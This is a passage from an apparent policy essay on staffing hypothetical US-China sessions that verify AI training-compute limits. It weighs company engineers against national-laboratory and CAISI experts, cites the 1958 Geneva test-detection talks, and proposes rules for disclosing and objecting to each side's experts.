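The best reason to have engineers at a session is that they notice technical mistakes. An official might tell China that the Texas chips were too slow to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, forgetting that this holds only in the 16-bit format. An engineer could correct the statement before China relied on it and answer the next question immediately.

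A company expert's quick answer might also sound like an official admission, or present her employer's preferred version of events as fact. The commission's rules should allow only the commissioner to commit the United States, and its records should mark a witness's answer as information from the company. It would be harder to stop her from defending her employer by leaving something out, since officials would need to know enough to notice.

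That is a good argument for government experts, and the national laboratories employ some. Lawrence Livermore runs a supercomputer with more than 40,000 advanced processors for nuclear weapons research. Many of its staff already hold clearances, and the laboratory would gain no commercial advantage from seeing a utilisation figure from OpenAI. Most of the laboratories' staff work for private contractors, but the government pays for the work. Testing bodies such as CAISI could also supply people who understand safety evaluations. They might be less independent, because CAISI needs developers' cooperation and hires from the same small group of specialists as the developers do.

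Neither group would know what happened in Texas. A Livermore engineer could tell whether an explanation about cooling pumps was plausible, ask for the maintenance log and notice if the dates were wrong, but she couldn't supply the explanation herself. The delegation would do best with a government expert at the table and the company's engineer on call at home. It could call that engineer as a witness when written answers weren't enough.

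In 1958 the United States gave a company scientist a larger role than attending sessions when it chose James Fisk, a senior executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, to lead its experts at talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests. But Fisk was there to discuss seismic waves and radioactive dust, and he did not have to explain whether Bell had broken a treaty.

China would have to follow the same rules about its experts, and working for an institute wouldn't prove that someone was independent of Alibaba or DeepSeek. Before each session, the two sides could exchange their experts' names, along with each expert's employers and paid consulting work over the previous two years, and allow each other to object. Missile treaties similarly let governments reject individual inspectors. The right to object would need a limit, or a delegation could use it to exclude the other side's most knowledgeable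 experts.
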